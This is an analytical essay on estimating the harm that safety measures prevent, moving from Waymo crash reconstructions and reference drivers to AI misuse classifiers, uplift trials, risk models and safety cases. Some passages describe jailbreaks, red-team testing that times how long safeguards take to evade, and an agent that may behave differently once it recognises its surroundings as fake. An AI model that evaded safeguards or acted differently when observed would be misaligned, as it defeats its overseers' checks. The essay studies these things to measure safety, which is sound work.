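### What happened in the Chandler simulations

The initiator is the road user whose unexpected action began the crash, and the responder is the one who had to react. Waymo's system avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the initiator and 32 of the 39 (82%) in which it replaced the responder.

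| Waymo's system replaces | Avoided without urgent action | Avoided by hard braking or swerving | Collided, less severely | Hit from behind, unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Responder | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 39 |

In 20 of the 32 responder cases, ordinary defensive driving was enough, such as slowing early for a car edging into an intersection, and no hard braking or urgent evasion was needed. Waymo's *Replaying real life*, a summary for the public, calls these the "vast majority" of responder cases, which overstates the share.

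The perfect score for initiators was easier to achieve than it looks. If a person caused a crash by running a red light, replacing them with software that stops at red lights leaves hardly any crash to avoid. These 52 simulations confirm that the system doesn't repeat mistakes people made, which is a real benefit, but they don't test whether it makes mistakes of its own.

The 82% has a different problem, which is that it counts only crashes the original driver failed to avoid. The original drivers avoided none of these crashes, so almost any replacement will do better. Suppose two equally good drivers each crash in a random 10% of dangerous situations. Out of 1,000 such situations, the first driver crashes in 100. If we rerun those 100 with the second driver, 90 of the crashes disappear, although the second driver is no safer. This bias always favours the replacement, but it is probably smaller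 in practice because real failures are less random, since some situations are hard for everyone and some drivers are drunk.

### Comparing with an attentive driver

One remedy is to test a second replacement driver in the same crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) do this in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study that Waymo first released in 2022. They use a reference model of how an attentive human would have behaved in the same event. The modeled driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. They acknowledge that no real person drives this consistently.

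The most important part of the model is its response time. Older models often assume a fixed delay before the driver brakes. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, traditional methods make people seem too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones. In NIEON, the simulated driver starts with an expectation, for instance that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and acts once enough contrary evidence has built up. Analysts mark by hand when the surprising evidence begins and ends, and a statistical model fitted to recordings of real driving estimates the delay from those times. The simulated driver then brakes at up to about 0.85 g, with or without swerving.

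The comparison covers the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's system had to brake or swerve hard. The system avoided 12 of these collisions and made the other 4 less severe, while NIEON, the attentive human in the comparison, avoided 10. Waymo's system removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, so the system left less than half as much risk as NIEON did. All the remaining collisions involved a vehicle turning left across the driver's path. In three of NIEON's six collisions, it hadn't begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

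The estimated benefit depends heavily on which driver the system is compared with. There were 36 crashes that a responder might have avoided, excluding the three in which another vehicle hit the system from behind. Waymo's system prevented 32 of them compared with the original drivers, but only 2 compared with NIEON, which would have avoided 30 of those 32. An attentive person driving at Waymo's speeds would therefore have achieved most of the gain over the original drivers.

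The condition about Waymo's speeds is important because NIEON takes over from Waymo's system only when the conflict begins. It starts with the system's speed and position, so it also avoids the 20 crashes that the system avoided by driving defensively. A real attentive driver might have approached faster and avoided fewer crashes, or more cautiously and avoided more. In one of the 16 cases, NIEON did slightly worse than the person who actually crashed. That person had been driving just under the speed limit, while NIEON took over from Waymo's system at the limit and couldn't slow down in time.

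### The Santa Monica collision

Waymo has used a model of this kind to make a claim about a single event. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo reported that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, and it called the difference a demonstration of its system's safety benefit. Waymo didn't name the model or give its inputs in the statement, but it seems likely to be NIEON.

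The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has confirmed part of this account. The preliminary findings in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describe a 9-year-old who got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it. They put the Waymo car's speed at 17 mph before it braked and report minor injuries. They don't include the speed at impact or an assessment of what a human driver would have done.

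Some rough physics shows how much the 14 mph figure depends on timing. A car that brakes at a constant rate slows according to

*impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance*

At 0.85 g, slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes about 3.0 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 takes about 1.1 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the difference in a quarter of a second. So, if the Waymo car and the modelled human brake equally hard, the human hits at 14 mph rather than 6 only because they start braking a quarter of a second later. Attentive people's response times differ by at least that much, but NIEON uses a single best estimate of response time, and Waymo gave a single speed with no range.

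Approach speed matters at least as much. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a careful human would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and never needed a panic stop. The formula supports his argument, because if the Waymo car had braked from 15 mph, starting at the same spot and equally hard, it would have stopped before reaching the child (15² = 225, which is less than 17² − 6² = 253). The speed limit where the car hit the child was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

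A reference model that starts from the same 17 mph can't capture this. Waymo may well be right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, and if so, the child was hit less hard as a result. But that doesn't show the child was better off than with a careful human driver, who might have been going more slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, focuses on whether the car approached with appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

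A newer model may eventually fill this gap. Waymo (2026) describes a Reference Driver (ReD) that can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the assumptions. ReD also runs automatically, so analysts don't have to decide when the surprise began.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that keeps predicting where the other vehicle might go, assuming at first that it will obey the rules of the road. Surprise accumulates as the driver's current plan looks worse. Past a threshold, the driver makes a new plan to brake, steer or both, which it can revise later. The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming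 car drifting into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, a car turning right into the driver's path, where its median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

This is good evidence for conflicts between two vehicles, but we can learn little from it about Santa Monica. Schumann and colleagues say the model needs further work on how drivers detect movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and on road users hidden behind objects.

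### How the assumptions affect the result

The same experiments show how much the estimate depends on the assumed driver. When an oncoming car headed straight for them at a medium angle, most people in the simulator crashed, and the driver model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. An engineer who used this model as the baseline for a new safety device would find either 82 or 52 crashes per 100 runs to prevent, depending on that one setting.

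Other researchers have met the same problem with driver aids. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) reports that Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017) found that the driver model had a large effect on the estimated benefit. The 2019 paper simulated automatic braking and steering to avoid cyclists and pedestrians without modeling the driver, and it recommends that future studies model the driver and the system together.

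Reconstructions also assume how the other party behaves. In the Chandler simulations the other road user never reacts, which probably understates how well Waymo's system would do, because people often brake or swerve at the last moment. But the reconstructions mostly leave out surrounding traffic, so a simulated swerve that avoids one car can't hit another.

Even the reconstruction of the original crash is partly an estimate. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reconstruction may get the force of the impact about right, while the movements before it depend on the analyst's assumptions and software. Studies of rear-end crashes commonly assume that the car in front slowed at a constant rate, but Wu and colleagues found much more varied patterns in recordings of 303 crashes and near-crashes. These differences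 matter for a comparison like the one with NIEON, where fractions of a second decide the result. The Chandler studies used one reconstruction per crash, so they don't show how often a slightly different one would have reversed the outcome. Using several plausible reconstructions of each crash would have given a range of results.

Wu and colleagues also warn that detailed crash databases lean towards severe cases. Chandler's set is complete, but only for fatal crashes, and all of them involved human drivers alone. It therefore can't contain a crash that a person would have avoided easily and Waymo's system would have caused. A full estimate would have to cover every type of conflict:

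*expected crashes = sum over conflict types of (how often the driver gets into the conflict × chance of a crash once in it)*

Rerunning old crashes helps mainly with the second factor, and only for conflicts people have already had. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, which describes a broader Waymo programme, adds scenarios from the company's own test driving and from experts' knowledge of the system. These additions help, but the tests still cover only failures that someone has seen or imagined.

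The best test would be to compare simulated benefits with what later happens on the road. Such checks seem to be rare, partly because, as Scanlon notes, a deployed system has to accumulate mileage before anyone can analyse it, and by then the software has usually changed. Physical tests can be done earlier, but they don't always provide all the data needed. In the project behind *Safety benefit assessment*, the car avoided the crash in every track test the researchers used, so the tests gave no information about impact speeds.

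Waymo's simulated results allow a crude comparison with its record on the road. Across both roles, the simulated system avoided 84 of 91 crashes (92%), close to the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes that the company reports from the road. The pattern is also similar. The simulated system could do nothing only when it was hit from behind, and Waymo's advantage on the road is much smaller for rear-end crashes than at intersections. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement may be luck, because the software, the cities and the severity of the crashes all differ, and the road figure includes any new kinds of crash that the system causes, while the simulated figure leaves them out.

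### Replaying blocked answers and halted agents

An AI developer can rerun events more exactly than a road-safety researcher can, if it has kept the records. The log contains the whole conversation up to the block, whereas a road-safety researcher may have to work out speeds from photographs. The developer can also run the unprotected system itself, with the classifier switched off, instead of relying on a reference model. It can generate the blocked answer without sending it to anyone and have experts grade whether the answer is accurate and dangerous. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it makes sense to generate each answer many times and record how often it is dangerous.

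The developer can also rerun the same requests with each safeguard off in turn, then several off at once. This directly shows how much the safeguards overlap, which Kahane could only estimate for belts and airbags.

Waymo's early road tests, in which a trained operator sat in the car and could take over, are a close precedent for reconstructing what an agent would have done if a monitor had not halted it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how, after a takeover, the company simulated what the software would have done over the next few seconds. Scanlon and colleagues report 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles in 2019. The 29 are an estimate of the collisions that the operators prevented, although all 47 events carried a low risk of injury.

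A developer could treat a halted agent in much the same way. It would copy the files, accounts and tools as they were when the monitor stopped the agent, isolate the copy from the outside world, and let the agent continue there. If the agent deletes a database in the copy, it would probably have deleted the real one, and that harm would not have depended on anyone else's actions. The main difficulty is that an agent's task may run for hours, compared with a few seconds for Waymo's simulations, and the copy has to imitate websites, other programs and colleagues' replies throughout. Errors build up, and an agent that recognises its surroundings as fake may behave differently.

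Blocked answers are harder to simulate, because an answer does no harm until somebody uses it. A crash simulation can treat the other party as unresponsive because the event is over in seconds and momentum largely determines the outcome. If we treated the user as unresponsive, the simulation would never show any harm. A real user might misread the answer, lack the equipment, lose interest, or come back with more questions. A developer could have a second AI model play the user, but would have very little data to fit this reference model to. NIEON's designers had recordings of real near-crashes, and there are no comparable recordings of people carrying out dangerous instructions.

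Replay can still narrow the count. The invented classifier from earlier flagged about 1,090 conversations. If replay showed that 60 of them would have led to a dangerous answer, the classifier can't have prevented more than 60 harms, leaving aside follow-up questions and deterrence. The true number in that example was 18, but we couldn't tell from the 60 answers which 18 people would have caused harm and had no other way to do it.

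If developers test a new classifier only on harmful conversations that the old one missed, the comparison unfairly favors the new one, because the old one failed in every case. Putting a new driver in a set of old crashes creates the same bias. Testing both classifiers on a random sample of all traffic would be fairer, but harmful requests are so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

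The conversion from impact to injury has no real equivalent for AI safeguards. Road-safety researchers can estimate the risk of injury from an impact speed because they have records of many people in crashes, both injured and uninjured. A similar estimate for AI would need records of what people did after they received a dangerous answer. While the safeguards are running, only people the safeguards missed receive such answers, and they may be more skilled or more determined than those who were blocked.

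## The case for modelling the steps from request to harm

For the worst harms, there may never be records of what people did with dangerous answers. As far as anyone knows, nobody has started an epidemic with a chatbot's help, so there is no harm rate to compare and no event to reconstruct. Quantitative risk modellers therefore break the path from a request to the final harm into steps, estimate each step separately and multiply the results. Engineers assess nuclear power stations in a similar way, using failures of parts such as pumps and valves because meltdowns are too rare to count.

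A simple model has three factors:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

To estimate prevented harm, the modeller runs the model with and without the safeguard and takes the difference.

The chance of success can usually be split further, into the chances of completing each step. If an attacker must complete four steps, with chances of 50%, 40%, 50% and 10%, the whole attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and a safeguard that halves any one of those chances halves the total. But some steps have several routes. For example, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that there is more than one way to obtain a biological agent. An attacker who can try three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, completes that step 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A safeguard that closes one route completely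 lowers this only to 19%, so it is 30% effective. A modeller who left out the other two routes would estimate that it was 100% effective.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

The most detailed public models of this kind are those of Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They cover nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by states. Each gives a yearly damage figure in dollars:

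*expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack*

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying data out. The tactics come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario works, so the modellers multiply the tactics' chances of success, each conditional on success at the step before.

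They first estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using crime data, security firms' reports and case studies. Then they ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given test problem. The problems come from the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities. An expert might have to estimate how many gangs would attack small businesses if an AI could solve a given puzzle, or how often they would break in.

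No data show how results on the puzzles relate to what gangs can do, so the answers are judgements. Murray and colleagues collected them through a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. The work is slow. One scenario, ransomware against small businesses, needed 50 such estimates from each person, and only 9 of the 43 experts approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

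To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible damage figures. Each round uses only one expert because some people guess high on everything. If a round mixed experts, their errors would partly cancel and the spread would be too narrow.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because of the shape of the estimates. The estimates without AI had a long upper tail, which raised their average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges for damage with AI, so the average fell even where they expected little change.

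### How far human and simulated experts differed

Murray and colleagues could compare simulated experts with human experts only on ransomware against small businesses. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

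These gaps compound. If three quantities are each 55% too low, their product is about one-eleventh of the correct value. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate, although the two groups nearly agreed on every probability.

This comparison doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The human experts made some odd estimates too. One gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every test problem, however hard. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts understate total risk, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

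### Adding a safeguard to the model

All nine models leave safeguards out. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because determined people could still get around the safeguards of the time. They suggest that a later version could include one more factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Since attackers can also work without AI, this factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds:

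*prevented harm = (1 − chance of access) × (harm with AI − harm without AI)*

Using one average chance of access for all attackers can mislead, because the people who get past a safeguard are probably the more capable ones. Suppose there are nine amateurs for every professional, and a safeguard stops 90% of the amateurs and 20% of the professionals. It stops 83% of attackers overall, but if professionals would cause 80% of the AI-added damage without the safeguard, it prevents only 34% of that damage.

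The same model can be used in reverse to calculate how effective a safeguard must be to keep harm at a tolerable level. Anterola and colleagues estimate that an AI model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion of cybercrime damage a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. To bring that below $1 billion, a reference point they take from California law, safeguards and access controls would have to cut effective exposure by about 98.5% from its level under public access.

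That target is no more reliable than the $68 billion figure. Anterola and colleagues scale their figures to an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other inputs as their own illustrative guesses. They also do not count the damage that defenders might prevent with the same AI.

For biological harms, some researchers skip most of the steps and ask experts about the final outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around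 a model's refusals) and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Taken at face value, the answers imply that the measures reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would notice any difference. But the question covered the measures as a package, so the AI safeguards might account for nearly all of that reduction or very little of it, with DNA screening accounting for the rest.

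Estimates for broader questions are even less useful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, put the five-year likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, and from weapons and cyberattacks, above 10% even with "pragmatic mitigations". A developer can't tell from such estimates which mitigation helped, or at which step.

### What uplift trials measure

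Experiments can replace guesses for one factor, how much AI improves a person's chance of success. An uplift trial estimates this by randomly assigning people to attempt a task with AI or with other tools and comparing their success rates. Murray and colleagues would prefer such trials to expert judgement, but note that they are costly and sometimes impossible, since nobody can recruit state hackers for a realistic experiment. Less skilled attackers are easier to study. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges.

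Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had a fully equipped laboratory and the internet, but no instructions or teacher. A randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off.

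Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The AI group did better on some parts of the work, such as cell culture, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though this difference could be chance. It also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

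Because the classifiers were off, the AI group shows what novices could do without that safeguard. If AI added nothing to their chance of finishing, blocking them would have prevented no harm, however often the classifiers fired, but the trial was too small to establish this. With 4 and 5 successes, the true effect on completing all three tasks could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Reliably detecting a one-point gain would take roughly 10,000 people in each group.

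Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio got a very different result on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. The absolute level was still low. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts it at about 17% with AI and 5% without. (Those rounded rates differ by a factor of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model and not from simple division.)

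### Why the two trials differ

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap. Better AI doesn't explain it, because the models came from roughly the same period. In the computer-based study, participants could submit the AI's answer, and AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, participants had to keep cells alive for weeks. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing how to do things by hand.

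Hong and colleagues also found that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. The main result required success at all three tasks, so help with one could do little for participants stuck on another.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A risk model should therefore apply the 4.16 figure to the planning steps and the Active Site result to the physical steps, rather than multiply a person's overall chance of causing an epidemic by 4.16.

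In the computer-based study, most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty obtaining the information despite safeguards, which suggests a probability of access close to 1. I would not apply that figure to a modern classifier, though.

Only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter protections than its earlier models. People answering test questions may also look less suspicious than people planning an attack.

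### Trials on later models

AI companies release new models faster than researchers can run trials. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the Active Site researchers notes that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

Later trials mostly test written plans, which are quicker to produce and grade. In Anthropic's trials, listed by Anterola and colleagues, people with biology expertise who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without AI, and those who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences between models may be due to chance.

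Anthropic ran another virology trial for Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the results, average scores ranged from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with Mythos Preview. Plans averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

These scores don't convert directly into a chance of success. If one critical failure ruins a plan and failures occur independently, the share of plans with no critical failures would be about 0.14% at an average of 6.6 failures per plan and 1.4% at an average of 4.3. The average number of failures would fall by about a third and the chance of a sound plan would rise tenfold, but nearly all plans would still fail. The relevant input to a risk model is the change in the chance of a sound plan, and the average score is a poor guide to it.

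Some laboratory evidence points to more uplift than Active Site found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding is again about written plans. The finding about laboratory tasks is more worrying, but a modeller can't calculate uplift from it without a success rate for similar novices who had no AI.

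Even a good trial's results may not reflect what real attackers could do. METR's post suggests that participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well (40% never uploaded an image, for example), which would make the trial understate the danger. On the other hand, Active Site supplied a laboratory and all the materials, which a real novice would have to obtain.

### Checking experts' guesses against a trial

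The Active Site trial also allowed a rare test of expert elicitation. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast of completing all three tasks | Internet only | With AI |
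|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The specialists who knew the work best were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The overall medians imply that AI would add 15 percentage points. A risk model built on that guess would have credited a classifier with a large benefit among people like these, but the trial found no clear advantage from AI for a classifier to prevent.

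Parry and colleagues also found that the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial showed that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. A fivefold uplift would only about double the risk, which is reasonable because the forecast also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, and AI help for novices would hardly affect those. Multiplying the whole risk by five would therefore overstate how much harm a safeguard against helping novices could prevent.

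### A worked estimate for a classifier

The following example uses invented numbers. A classifier fires 10,000 times in a year, and 2% of those firings, or 200, involve people with harmful intent. Of those 200, 40% have no equally good alternative, such as another AI model that would answer, which leaves 80 people. For each of them, the blocked answers would have raised the chance of causing harm by one percentage point.

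*harms averted = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.8*

The classifier therefore prevents about one harm for every 12,500 firings. The invented classifier at the start prevented one for every 60, mainly because nearly a third of the harmful conversations in that example would have led to harm. The estimate of 0.8 leaves out people the classifier deters from trying. It also counts all harms equally, though a few extreme cases may account for most of the damage.

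Now suppose that each of the last three factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with harmful intent | 0.67% | 2% | 6% |
| Share of those without an equal alternative | 13% | 40% | 120% |
| Gain in chance of causing harm (points) | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| **Harms averted** | **0.03** | **0.8** | **about 22** |

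The range runs from 0.03 to about 22, a factor of more than 700. The upper end should be 18, because the share of people who lack an alternative cannot exceed 100%.

The three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent and each has a 95% range of a factor of three either way, the combined 95% range is a factor of about 6.7 either way, or from 0.12 to 5.4. But a modeller who is alarmed about misuse may guess too high on all three estimates, in which case the wider range is more appropriate.

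### False precision and what to measure next

Critics of such models object that multiplying guesses gives false precision. A figure such as "0.8 harms averted" looks like a measurement, although nobody has measured any of the factors behind it. The objection is especially serious for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues concede that nobody can check their approach against past outcomes in this area, because the modern record contains essentially no successful sophisticated attacks. A modeller might also have left out a step or a route to harm, and putting uncertainty ranges on the included factors would not reveal the omission.

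Defenders reply that modelling the steps helps people see where they disagree and which factor most needs measuring. Anterola and colleagues treat their failure to produce a usable biological threshold as an example, because they learned from it that tests cover the planning steps well but good estimates of what AI adds to the physical steps are missing.

This reply is stronger when some factors are much more uncertain than others. If all three factors in the invented example are uncertain by a factor of three, measuring one perfectly only narrows the combined error from 6.7-fold to 4.7-fold. If one factor is uncertain by a factor of ten and the other two by 1.5, measuring the most uncertain one perfectly narrows the combined error from about 11-fold to 1.8-fold. Murray and colleagues found that their cyber models were closer to the first case, with no single factor explaining most of the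 uncertainty in total risk.

A classifier's developer is probably in a better position, because some factors are much easier to measure than others. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and found harmful intent in 20, they would estimate the share with harmful intent at between about 1.2% and 3.1%, provided they can recognise it. The gain in the chance of causing harm is much harder to measure. Applying the range from the Active Site trial to the 80 people in the example would give anything from 8 extra harms to about 6 averted, which is too wide even to show that the classifier helps.

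A wide range of estimates can still settle a decision if the costs on one side are much larger than on the other. Suppose each of the 9,800 firings on harmless users costs $5 in wasted time, or $49,000 in total. At the low estimate of 0.03 harms averted, the classifier pays for itself if a typical harm costs more than about $1.7 million. An epidemic would easily cost that much, though a stolen password would not. But this argument requires a gain above zero, which the best trial so far has not shown for novices in a laboratory.

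## The case for bounding the remaining risk instead

A developer that can't tell whether its classifier averted 0.03 harms or 22 may still show that little risk remains. People who write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) hold that a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to show only that. The developer sets a limit in advance and argues that the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is below it.

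An upper bound on harm is easier to defend than an estimate because the only error that matters is setting it too low. If the acceptable limit is one serious harm a year and the developer can show that the model will cause fewer than 0.5, nobody has to find out whether the true figure is 0.4 or 0.0004. Two experts could disagree widely about how much harm the safeguards prevented and still agree that the model is safe to release.

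### The AI Security Institute's example

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several collaborators wrote a full example for misuse safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer whose model could, without safeguards, help novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause some large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the expected harm the model adds, counted for instance in deaths or dollars a year, is below a threshold. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, such thresholds allow a developer to base a release decision on a safeguard test.

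The developer first measures how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the protected model to fulfil them. Each answer is graded from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The results give a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, testers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal methods the team isn't allowed to use.

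The next step is a risk model with estimated steps, like those in the previous section, but built around time. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a successful attempt does, and how the chance of success grows with time spent. They estimate that growth separately for people with no AI and people with an unprotected AI. Safeguards slow people down. If work takes five weeks with the unprotected AI and getting past the safeguards takes another five, a user of the protected AI needs ten weeks to reach the same chance of success.

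*added risk = attempts × damage per success × (chance of success with the protected AI − chance of success with no AI)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 novices a year each work for ten weeks and then give up. Testers find that evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so a novice completes only five weeks of work in that time.

| | Chance of success in ten weeks | Successes per year |
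|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| AI without safeguards | 5% | 2.0 |
| AI with safeguards | 1% | 0.4 |

The protected AI adds 0.2 successes a year (0.4 minus 0.2). If the developer's limit is 0.25, it can release the model.

Safeguards can weaken after release as more people look for ways around them. The developer in the example therefore keeps testing its safeguards, and its testers also search the internet and black markets for methods others have found. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

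Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, but they check it with a simulation in which all the safeguards suddenly fail because of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any harmful request. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because each attempt takes a long time. A harm that somebody could cause in a few days would leave no such margin, and Clymer and colleagues treat that case as an open problem.

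### Why cautious assumptions don't give prevented harm

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes, for example, that AI affects risk only by saving people time and that the number of attempts is fixed. The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract anybody new, which seems optimistic. They accept that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

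To bound the remaining risk, the developer should guess high on the number of attempts and the damage, but low on the chance of success without AI, because the calculation subtracts that chance. If experts put it at 0.8% instead of 0.5%, the added risk in the invented example falls from 0.2 to 0.08, and the AI model looks safer than it is.

The same table also gives a figure for prevented harm, 1.6 successes a year (2.0 minus 0.4), but conservative assumptions distort it. If the developer assumed 40 attempts to be safe and the true number is 10, the bound still holds, but the safeguards prevented only 0.4 successes, so the estimate of 1.6 is four times too high. Other cautious choices make the estimate too low. For example, testers who are more skilled than real novices make the safeguards look easier to beat. A developer that has made cautious assumptions throughout may therefore not know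 whether its figure for prevented harm is too high or too low.

The example also relies on the counterfactual more than the general argument for safety cases implies. The chance of success with the protected AI comes from the curve for the unprotected AI, shifted to allow for the time spent on evasion. Experts therefore still have to estimate what people could do without the safeguards, although the estimate doesn't have to be exact.

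### What Anthropic's classifier tests show

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence of this kind about its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers the first version. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare an older design with three newer ones:
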